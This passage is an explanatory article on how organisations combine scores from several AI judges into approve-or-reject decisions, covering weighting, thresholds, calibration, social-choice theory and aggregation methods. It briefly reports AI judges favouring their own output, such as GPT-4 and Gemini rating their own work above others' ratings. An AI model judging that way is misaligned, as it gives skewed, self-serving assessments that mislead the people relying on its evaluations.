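# Combining the scores of several AI judges into one decision to approve or reject

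## How a panel of AI judges reaches a verdict

An AI judge is a language model (the kind of AI system that runs chatbots) prompted or trained to score an item or give a verdict on it. The item might be a chatbot's answer, a piece of code, a research paper or a social media post. Some organisations have several judges, called a panel, score the same item, then combine the scores into one number and approve the item if the number reaches a threshold. The judges can be different models, or one model given several prompts that each tell it to represent a different perspective, such as patient safety or legal compliance.

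The idea took its present form in 2024, when Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed in *Replacing Judges with Juries* to replace the single large judge that most evaluators then used, OpenAI's GPT-4, with a Panel of LLM (large language model) Evaluators. The panel had three smaller models from three companies. Each model scored an answer separately, and a voting function combined the scores. On question-answering tests and in ranking chatbots, the panel agreed with human judgements better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

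Much of the appeal of using a panel was protection against bias, since models tend to favour their own output. In one ranking of chatbots, Verga and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. If models from different companies have different biases, pooling their scores should partly cancel those biases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces this hope to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. It shows that if voters are each right more than half the time and make errors independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority about 78% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kohli's nine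 judges shared so many errors that they provided about as much information as two independent ones.

People also use several judges to cover different concerns. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how engineers at the internet company Cloudflare developed their code-review system. They first tried several existing AI review tools, which were not flexible enough for a company of Cloudflare's size. Next they gave one model a rough prompt to find bugs, but it returned many vague suggestions and reported some syntax errors that did not exist. They then split the work among up to seven specialised reviewers, for security, performance, documentation and so on, and told each one what to look for and what to ignore.

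### Where panels approve and reject

Some companies use this kind of scoring to check their own AI systems' answers before releasing them. *LLM judge in Guardrails*, from the software company Cloudera, describes a set-up in which one judge model grades each answer on harmlessness, following its instructions and relevance, with default weights of 50, 30 and 20 out of 100. The software blocks any answer that scores below a threshold, which by default lies between 70 and 75.

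Conference organisers have screened papers in a similar way. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference for research in which AI systems were the main authors. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rated each of 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 174 papers with an average below 4.0 were rejected on that basis alone. Human experts reviewed the other 79, and the programme committee accepted 48 of them after considering both the AI and human reviews.

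In content moderation, judges decide whether a post violates a platform's policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested a majority vote of three model labels at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each verdict has lower stakes than the word "moderation" suggests, because Pinterest uses these labels only to estimate how much violating content its users see, not to take action against individual posts.

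Code review shows the widest range of practice. At Cloudflare, a coordinating model reads the specialists' findings and approves or blocks the proposed change. It blocks any change with a critical finding but approves one with a single warning. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's system, in which a team of AI agents finds bugs and ranks them by severity, but a human decides whether to approve the change. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied juries of one to six models that accept an AI-written database query only if every member judges it correct. They chose unanimity because a wrongly accepted query can silently corrupt later analysis, while a wrongly rejected one just goes to a human for review.

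### The pipeline and its formula

Before any item arrives, whoever runs the panel picks the judges and fixes a weight for each. The weights are shares of the total and sum to 1. Each judge then scores the item without seeing the other scores. A combining rule turns the scores into one number, and the operator's software compares that number with the threshold. Write sᵢ for the score from judge i, wᵢ for that judge's weight and t for the threshold. If the combining rule is the weighted average, the whole procedure is:

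S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Approve if S ≥ t; otherwise reject.

The screening at Agents4Science used three judges, a weight of 1/3 for each, and t = 4.0, so a paper needed 12 points in total from its three reviewers. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of several judges "LLM-as-a-jury". It describes simple averaging, which gives each judge equal weight, as the most common way to combine their scores, and notes that this implicitly treats all the judges as equally reliable.

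Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, implements the formula almost exactly. The checks it combines can be AI judges or plain text comparisons, and the user can give each a weight of any size because the program divides by the total weight. In an example from Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics*, one check tests whether the output equals "Hello world" (weight 2) and another tests whether it contains "world" (weight 1). The output "Goodbye world" fails the first check and passes the second, so its combined score is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.33, which fails at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.2. Promptfoo warns that the threshold "can override individual assertion verdicts", where an assertion is a single check. If the user sets no threshold, every check with a nonzero weight must pass.

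Voting fits the same formula. If a yes counts as 1, a no counts as 0 and the judges have equal weights, S is the share of yes votes. Requiring a majority of three judges then means setting t = 2/3, and requiring unanimity, as Ullah and Serwadda do, means setting t = 1. Cloudflare's rule does not fit the formula, because one critical finding blocks a change even if the other reviewers find no problems. Some rules combine an average with a minimum for each score. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for deciding whether a language model is reliable enough for financial work, takes a weighted average of seven scores from 0 to 5. For high-stakes uses, it recommends requiring an average of at least 4.0 and no single score below 3.

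### Two aims behind one formula

The formula leaves open what S stands for, and people use it for two purposes that call for different treatment.

Some panels estimate a fact, such as whether a database query returns the right rows. To check this, Ullah and Serwadda ran each query on ten databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query every time. If two judges disagree about such a query, at least one of them is wrong. Combining their verdicts is a way to remove errors, and the operator can measure how well it works by counting false approvals (bad items that pass) and false rejections (good items that fail). Dobi and colleagues also had an answer key, which consisted of labels from policy experts. In two policy areas, their majority of three model labels scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single review by a trained human on F1, a measure that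 penalises both missed violations and false alarms. A majority of three human reviews scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single review.

Other panels balance perspectives that may legitimately differ. A lawyer and a nurse might agree on every fact about a draft leaflet, including how patients will respond, and still score it differently because the lawyer gives priority to legal caution and the nurse to clarity. Neither need be mistaken, so there is no correct combined score to check against. Somebody has to decide how much legal caution matters relative to clarity and set the weights accordingly.

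The meaning of a judge's weight depends on the panel's purpose. When a panel estimates a fact, a judge deserves more weight if it is right more often, which test data can show. A judge on a panel that balances perspectives gets more weight because its concern matters more, and accuracy data cannot be used to determine how much more. Qian and colleagues find that simple averaging assumes equally reliable judges, but that assumption applies to panels that estimate facts. In a panel of perspectives, equal weights would imply that all the concerns are equally important.

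The division is not entirely sharp, because people disagree about many questions that look factual. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) show that this disagreement affects how one should grade a panel. They compared 32 models with human annotators on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% choose a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the 30% label and one that picks the 10% label are equally wrong when measured against the majority label, but they err in different directions when measured against the full spread of human answers. A panel that always unanimously gave the majority label would be perfect on the first measure while reproducing none of the disagreement. Li and colleagues therefore treat human disagreement as not necessarily noise. Matching a spread of opinion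 is still a task with a right answer, which one can look up in the annotators' responses, but those responses don't determine how much each opinion should count towards an approval.

The two purposes are easy to confuse. *LLM Juries*, a documentation page for Comet's Opik, another tool for testing AI applications, presents a component that averages several judges into "a single ensemble score". In the example panel, one judge looks for hallucinations (claims that a model has made up), one looks for compliance risks, and one rates helpfulness in dialogue. These judges answer different questions, although the words "jury" and "ensemble" suggest a group that answers the same question so that its members' errors cancel. If the compliance judge objects and the helpfulness judge does not, there may be no error to cancel, since an answer can be both helpful and illegal.

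In Comet's sample exchange, a user asks for a summary of the compliance requirements for taking on customers at a fintech firm. The AI system replies: "No need for KYC; just accept the payment." KYC, short for "know your customer", refers to the identity checks that financial firms must carry out. The component weights each judge's result equally, so compliance makes up one third of the combined score, and the separate scores are kept only as metadata for diagnosis. Yet in *Compliance risk*, Comet recommends the same compliance judge for controlling which answers reach users in finance, healthcare and law, and advises sending escalated cases to human reviewers. An operator who puts a threshold on the three-way average allows high scores from the other two judges to offset a low compliance score. This could be defensible if the operator thinks a gain in helpfulness makes up for an equal loss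 in compliance, but an operator can install the component without having considered that trade-off.

### Three leaflets

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to draft leaflets for patients. Four AI judges score each draft from 0 to 1, one each for accuracy, clarity, legal compliance and patient safety, and the hospital approves a leaflet if the weighted average is at least 0.70. The decision depends on both facts and priorities. Whether a leaflet gives the right dose is a fact, and the accuracy judge can get it wrong. The hospital's weights express its priorities, such as how far good prose should make up for a legal weakness.

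| | Accuracy (weight 0.35) | Clarity (0.30) | Legal compliance (0.20) | Patient safety (0.15) | Combined score S | Verdict at t = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Approve |
| Leaflet B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.78 | Approve |
| Leaflet C | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Reject |

For leaflet A, the sum is 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.70, which rounds to 0.72. For leaflet B, the four terms are 0.3325, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.015, and their sum rounds to 0.78. Leaflet C gets 0.68 whatever the weights are, because all four judges gave it the same score.

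Every judge scored Leaflet A at or slightly above 0.70, and it passes. Leaflet B passes by the widest margin, even though the patient-safety judge gave it 0.10, because the other judges' high scores make up for the low one. Leaflet C misses the threshold by 0.02, although no judge objected to it strongly. A hospital choosing between B and C for its patients might well prefer C, but the formula ranks B higher.

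## What the scores mean and whether they can be added

A weighted average treats the judges' scores as amounts in a shared unit. Adding a clarity score to a legal score, as the hospital's software does, assumes that a tenth of a point means as much from one judge as from the other before weighting. Using a threshold of 0.70 also assumes that 0.70 marks a known standard on every judge's scale. A prompt such as "score this from 0 to 1" doesn't guarantee either assumption.

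Judges can differ in four ways that matter here. Leniency is how high a judge scores on average. Spread is how much its scores vary from item to item, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores agree when it scores the same item again. Calibration is how well its scores match an outside standard, such as expert ratings or the share of items that turn out to be sound.

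### The reviewers at Agents4Science

The screening at Agents4Science shows how much judges' scores can differ even when they follow the same instructions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all used the same prompt and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper needed an average score of 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 6 to reach the human experts, who did not see the AI reviews.

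Bianchi and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. Gemini's average was above the bar for advancing, while GPT-5's was well below it. On the 79 papers that a human also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, where the largest possible difference is 5. Gemini described one submission as "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results.

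The organisers had tried to prevent this by testing the AI reviewers before the conference on anonymised papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and revising the instructions to raise the correlation between the AI scores and the average human scores. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. It doesn't change if one reviewer adds two points to every score, so tuning a prompt for correlation can leave a large gap in leniency. The three AI reviewers' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, so they agreed moderately about which papers were better.

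In a hypothetical case, GPT-5 gives one paper a 2, Claude gives it a 4 and Gemini gives it a 6, so it averages 4.0 and advances. A second paper gets 4, 4 and 3 from the same judges, in the same order, so it averages 3.67 and fails. GPT-5's score for the second paper is 1.7 points above its usual score, while its score for the first is slightly below. Whether the right paper advanced depends largely on how good a paper has to be to get a 6 from Gemini, but the average treats that 6 like a 6 from any other judge.

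### Leniency

An obvious repair is to subtract each judge's mean from its scores, so that each number records how far above or below its usual level the judge placed the item. For a weighted average, this changes less than one might expect. Write mᵢ for the mean score of judge i:

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − mᵢ) = S − Σ wᵢmᵢ

The last term is the same for every item, so it doesn't change their order. At Agents4Science it equals 3.18, so a threshold of 4.0 on the original scores becomes 0.82 on the adjusted ones. The paper with 2, 4 and 6 still passes and the paper with 4, 4 and 3 still fails. In an average, a judge's generosity makes a fixed threshold easier to reach by the same amount for every item, but it doesn't give that judge more influence than the others.

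This result requires every judge to score every item, which doesn't always happen. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) lost all of Gemini 4 Argon's reviews of three papers because Google's safety filter flagged an image in each file. Suppose a paper at Agents4Science gets each reviewer's mean score, but one review goes missing. The paper would average about 2.7 without Gemini's score and about 3.6 without GPT-5's. Subtracting each reviewer's mean from its scores before averaging would remove this difference.

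When no scores are missing, leniency is a problem for setting the threshold, and current models differ greatly in how lenient they are. Leysen and colleagues had six models rate the same 150 ICLR submissions from 0 to 10. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an average score of 3.95 and rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or better. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave an average of 8.43 and rated 99% of them "weak accept" or better. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions in its previous round, and none of the six models came close to that rate.

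The same holds outside computer science. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. If an operator turned these recommendations into yes-or-no votes, the harshest model would vote no on every article.

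Upgrading a judge can have a similar effect to replacing it. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models rate ICLR submissions from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap. With that information, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of a smaller set of papers and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%.

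The two versions still agreed fairly well on which papers were better. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions, and the two versions' estimates correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers. When each version passed its own top 30%, they gave the same verdict on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. Passing the top 30% did not measurably improve their agreement with human reviewers. An operator who upgrades a judge but keeps the old threshold has probably changed the approval policy unintentionally.

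### Spread and real influence

Differences in spread distort an average more, because they can change the order of the items. If one judge's scores barely vary, they add nearly the same amount to every total, and the judges whose scores vary more determine which items rank highest. A judge's influence is therefore roughly its weight times the spread of its scores.

Suppose that the hospital looks back over a few hundred drafts and finds the following spreads.

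| Judge | Weight | Spread (standard deviation) | Weight × spread | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 18% |
| Clarity | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 | 63% |
| Legal compliance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 11% |
| Patient safety | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 8% |

Accuracy has the largest weight, but clarity has more than three times as much influence on the combined score. If the four judges' scores are uncorrelated, clarity accounts for 89% of the variance in that score. The product is only a rough guide because it ignores correlations between the judges' scores. A judge's exact share of the variance is wᵢ × cov(sᵢ, S) / var(S), where cov(sᵢ, S) is the covariance of the judge's scores with the combined score. Both figures describe ordinary drafts, and a rare, very low safety score can lower a total by much more than the table suggests.

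Standardising means subtracting each judge's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation. This gives all four judges a standard deviation of 1, so the nominal weights describe their influence much better. Standardising can also reverse a decision. For example, suppose drafts D and E have the same legal and safety scores, but D scores 0.20 higher on clarity and E scores 0.10 higher on accuracy. On the raw scores, D leads by 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.025. In standard deviations, D's advantage in clarity is 1 and E's advantage in accuracy is 2, so E leads by 0.35 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.40.

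Which order is right depends on why the spreads differ. If the clarity judge simply uses more of the scale, dividing by the spread corrects a distortion. But if the drafts really vary a lot in clarity and hardly at all in accuracy, dividing exaggerates small differences in accuracy and shrinks large ones in clarity. Someone has to read a sample of drafts to find out which is the case, because the scores alone can't settle it.

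Standardising is riskiest when a judge uses only a small part of its scale, which seems to be common. The twenty models that Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Standardising its ratings would put the remaining paper 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, so that one rating could outweigh the ratings of all the other judges.

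It may be better to ask for a finer score from the start. Guo tested GPT-6.1 Sol on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. The model's ratings on a four-point scale separated the two groups no better than chance, but its percentile estimates ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 66% of the time. The model had some information about quality that the four-point scale was too coarse to show.

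### Repeatability

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same judge can give the same item different scores. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026) by having AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers, according to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for only about a third. But depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

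A one-point change by one of three equally weighted judges moves the average by a third of a point, which matters only for items close to the threshold. The hypothetical paper with scores of 4, 4 and 3 is such a case, since one more point from any reviewer would have got it approved. Voss considers a reviewer that gives a 6 one week and a 7 the next to have failed at its most basic task, which seems too severe for a panel.

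Repeatability also varies between models. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had each model review ten papers ten times. Repeated ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, a second review changed the rating in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it wrote out a review before giving a rating. Some of the spread that gives a judge influence is therefore noise, so a judge can gain influence because its ratings are inconsistent.

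Human reviewers are an unsteady benchmark because they often disagree. *DeepInstructor* (2026), which presents an AI system for evaluating research ideas, reports that among 112,001 pairs of human reviewers who rated the same ICLR paper, only 34% gave the same score and 20% differed by four points or more. Each pair is two different people, so these figures are more comparable to disagreement between models than to one model's variation across repeated runs. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of AI judges were more consistent than human committees. Agreement between models from different families was less reliable, and sometimes worse than a random baseline.

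Noise is easy to reduce by averaging repeated runs. If the runs' errors are independent, averaging k runs divides the standard deviation of the error by √k, so four runs halve it. But averaging can't correct a judge that is consistently too generous. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) measured a model's agreement with a conference's real decisions using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With a fixed pass mark of 6, kappa stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 however many runs they averaged. It rose to 0.288 with a single run when they moved the pass mark so that the model rejected about as many papers as the conference had.

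### Calibration

A judge can rank items well and still be badly calibrated. Guo compared Claude Opus 5.5's percentile estimates with the mean rating of two human reviewers and found a correlation of 0.44. A third human reviewer's ratings of the same papers had a correlation of 0.23, although the samples were small enough that the difference could be chance. The model would reject nine in ten papers at the standard cut-off, but it may rank them at least as well as a human reviewer.

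Harsh judges aren't necessarily good at finding flaws either. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of the 200 published articles and asked the four models to review them again. The models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of their complaints about the original articles may have been fair, since published articles can contain errors. But a harsh recommendation from these models was weak evidence that they had found a particular flaw.

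*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa, 2026) compared AI judges' scores with experts' scores. Five models wrote explanations of how risky different types of merchant are and scored one another's explanations from 0 to 10. Twenty-six payments experts scored the same explanations. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, and averaging the five models' scores would not remove this difference, because it is already an average across the group. An operator who set a pass mark using expert scores and then applied it to the AI scores would approve too much.

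The bias also depended on whose work a judge was scoring. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own explanations 0.77 points above the mean of the other judges, while GPT-5.1 rated its own 0.33 points below. Hiding who wrote each explanation reduced these biases by about a quarter on average without reversing them. Subtracting a judge's overall mean doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the bias shifts the scores of some items and not others, which can change their order.

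If the panel estimates a fact and the operator has enough items with known answers, the operator can make scores comparable more directly by replacing each score with the share of items at that score that proved sound. Suppose 90% of the leaflets that one accuracy judge scores around 0.7 contain no factual error, but only 60% of those that another judge scores around 0.7 do. The two scores then become 0.9 and 0.6, and both estimate the probability that a leaflet contains no factual error. Combining these estimates is a separate problem, since the judges may be relying on the same evidence. This method cannot establish how many points of clarity are worth one point of legal caution.

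### Why scores need a common scale: Arrow and Sen

Economists met this difficulty when studying how a society could combine its members' preferences. Suppose first that judges only rank items. One judge ranks three leaflets X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so majority voting gives no consistent order.

Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must put X above Y. Second, the collective order of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.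 Third, no single person's preferences may always prevail.

An average of scores always produces a consistent order, but Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that scores avoid the problems of combining rankings only if they are comparable between persons. Suppose the legal judge gives X 0.80 and Y 0.70, while the clarity judge gives X 0.60 and Y 0.65. X has the higher total, 1.40 to 1.35. If the clarity judge's scale is stretched threefold around 0.60, X keeps its 0.60 and Y gets 0.75. The clarity judge still prefers Y, and all the gaps between its scores keep their proportions, but Y now leads by 1.45 to 1.40. If a judge's scores have meaning only in relation to each other, the winner has changed without any change in the judge's opinion.

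Sen's argument shows that Arrow's theorem still applies to a rule that ignores such rescaling. By independence, the collective order of X and Y can depend only on the two scores that each judge gave to X and Y. Stretching and shifting a scale can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 16 and subtracting 9.5 turns 0.60 and 0.65 into 0.10 and 0.90. If the rule has to treat these pairs alike, it can use only which leaflet each judge scored higher, which is the ranking information that Arrow's theorem covers.

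How comparable the scores must be depends on the rule used to combine them. Ranking items by their average score requires the judges to have a shared unit but not a shared zero point, which is why leniency left the order at Agents4Science unchanged. Taking the lowest score requires comparable levels, so that 0.60 for clarity is worse than 0.70 for safety. Comparing an average with a fixed threshold requires a shared unit and some knowledge of how lenient the judges are.

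Arrow's theorem is about ranking three or more options, so it applies most directly when items compete for places, as papers do at many conferences. A hospital that approves or rejects each leaflet separately doesn't need to rank them. It still has the rescaling problem, because stretching or shifting one judge's scale can change whether a leaflet is approved.

Standardising gives the scores a common unit by treating one standard deviation as equal for every judge. This violates Arrow's independence condition, because a standard deviation depends on all the other items in the batch. Suppose, for drafts D and E, that the hospital's worst-written drafts stop arriving and the spread of the clarity scores falls from 0.20 to 0.05. D's advantage in clarity grows from 1 standard deviation to 4, and D overtakes E, leading by 0.30 × 4 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.50, although no judge has changed its score for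 either draft. The hospital could prevent such reversals by calculating the spreads once, from a fixed reference set, but the choice of reference set would then determine how much accuracy makes up for a loss of clarity. When the judges assess different concerns, the hospital has to decide that trade-off according to its priorities before its weights of 0.35 and 0.30 can show how much each concern matters.

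## How the weights are chosen

Weights don't have to be based on importance. Some operators give every judge the same weight, as the organisers of Agents4Science did. Others give more weight to judges that are right more often, or use a program to fit the weights to data so that the combined score comes close to a target, such as human ratings.

### Weighting judges by accuracy

Suppose the judges vote yes or no on a factual question, such as whether a leaflet is free of dosage errors. Judge i votes correctly with probability pᵢ, whether the leaflet is sound or flawed, and the judges make their errors independently. Sound and flawed leaflets are equally common, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) showed that the best rule is then a weighted vote in which each judge's weight is:

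wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The fraction is the odds that the judge is right, so this is called the log-odds weight.

The proof, which *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) sets out, compares two explanations of the same votes. If the leaflet is sound, every yes vote is correct and every no vote is an error. Because the errors are independent, the probability of these votes is the product of pᵢ for the judges who voted yes and (1 − pᵢ) for those who voted no. If the leaflet is flawed, the two terms change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

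P(votes | sound) / P(votes | flawed) = [product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the yes votes] / [product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the no votes]

The leaflet is more likely to be sound than flawed when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the operator should approve when the log-odds weights of the yes votes add up to more than those of the no votes. No other rule does better, because this one picks the more likely explanation for every possible set of votes. If sound leaflets are more common than flawed ones, or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, only the threshold changes, not the weights.

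For example, take five judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best judge's weight is 2.20, the second judge's is 0.85, and the other three have 0.405 each. The last four weights add up to 2.06, which is less than 2.20, so the panel always decides as the best judge does and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote of the five is right about 82% of the time.

Using the accuracies themselves as weights gives the same decisions as a simple majority, because the weights add up to 3.4 and any three judges have at least 1.8 between them, which is more than half. The log-odds formula separates the judges more because going from 60% to 90% accuracy multiplies the odds of being right by six.

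Weak judges can be useful when the strong ones disagree. Suppose the second judge is also right 90% of the time. If the two strong judges agree, their verdict is final, and if they split, the majority of the other three decides. The panel is right about 93% of the time, compared with 90% for one strong judge and 88% for a simple majority. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a five-voter example with this structure, in which two voters have a weight of 1/3 each and three have a weight of 1/9 each.

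The formula gives a weight of zero to a judge that is right half the time. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its yes counts as a no. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time.

All of this assumes that the operator knows the true accuracies. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) finds that when they have to be estimated, no rule based on the estimates is optimal without some prior assumption about the accuracies. Small tests give especially unreliable weights for good judges. A judge that gets 17 of 20 test items right has an estimated weight of 1.73, one that gets 19 right has 2.94, and one that gets all 20 right has an infinite weight and overrules all the others. Li avoids this by adding one to both the correct and the incorrect count, which gives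 the judge with the perfect score a weight of ln(21/1) = 3.04.

Li also tested several rules on pairs of answers where the better answer was known, using 38 judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 104 judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench.

| Rule | Correct on JudgeBench | Correct on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
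| Log-odds weights, three most accurate judges only | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Log-odds weights beat the simpler rules, but dropping most of the judges helped more. That shouldn't happen if the formula's assumptions hold, since it already gives weak judges only as much influence as their accuracy justifies. It probably happened because many of the weaker judges shared errors, and the formula counted each judge as separate evidence.

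Li recommends keeping weak judges when the operator wants a probability instead of a verdict, because the full panel usually gave better probabilities after a final correction step. Those probabilities call for caution. After correction, even the simple majority's vote share on JudgeBench gave the right answer a typical probability of about 98%, which is hard to reconcile with a majority that is right 70% of the time.

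### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Measuring accuracy takes items with known answers, and an operator often has none. Dawid and Skene published a way round this in 1979. For yes-or-no votes, it works as follows:

1. Guess the answer to every item by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key. For each judge, count how often it votes yes on the supposedly sound items and how often it votes no on the supposedly flawed ones.
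3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is sound, by comparing the two explanations of its votes as before.
4. Treat the probabilities as a new answer key, in which an item can be 80% sound, and return to step 2. Stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose judge A votes yes on a leaflet while B and C vote no. In the first round, A agreed with the majority on 95% of all leaflets, B on 70% and C on 65%, with similar rates for sound and flawed leaflets. Their log-odds weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.62, so A outweighs B and C combined, and the method now gives the leaflet an 81% chance of being sound, reversing the majority vote it started from. In the next round, this leaflet counts mostly as an error by B and C, which lowers their estimated accuracy.

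The method works because independent judges who are usually right tend to agree with each other. The votes alone can't show whether the judges are independent or usually right. If most judges are usually wrong, their votes look the same as they would if most were usually right and the correct answers were reversed. If several judges share a mistake, their agreement makes them look accurate and makes a judge who avoids the mistake look inaccurate. Kohli tested Dawid–Skene and accuracy-based weights on four sets of items. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

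Dawid–Skene also needs a lot of data when judges give ratings instead of votes. On a five-point scale, it estimates a five-by-five table for each judge, showing how often the judge gives each rating to items at each true quality level. That takes 20 separate numbers per judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a method that uses the order of the ratings and needs only five: one for how sharply a judge's ratings respond to quality, and four for where the judge moves from one rating to the next. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold.

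### Learning the weights

Dawid–Skene gives a judge the same weight on every item, although a model might be good at checking medical claims and poor at checking legal ones. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the item. A small language model, GPT-2, reads each item and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The program also estimates how often each judge is right when the true answer is yes and when it is no. It adjusts these estimates until together they predict the judges' votes, and a penalty keeps overconfident judges from dominating. Training needs no correct answers, although Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled items to choose the settings.

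The experiments used panels of eight to ten small models to spot made-up claims in dialogue (HaluEval), judge whether answers are true (TruthfulQA) and predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer (Chatbot Arena).

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| SkillAggregation, item-dependent weights | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

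About half of the large gain on HaluEval came from having another model read the items rather than from better weights, since GPT-2 reached 78.8% when Sun and colleagues trained it only to imitate the majority vote. With only 1,000 items, the method did not reliably beat a simple majority. On Chatbot Arena, correcting the judges' bias helped more than weighting them. Some judges favoured whichever answer came first, and averaging their verdicts over both orders raised the simple majority to 66.3%.

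Qian and colleagues learn weights from comparisons between pairs of items. Their method, BT-sigma, gives each item i a quality sᵢ and each judge k a noise level σₖ. The probability that judge k prefers item i to item j is then:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

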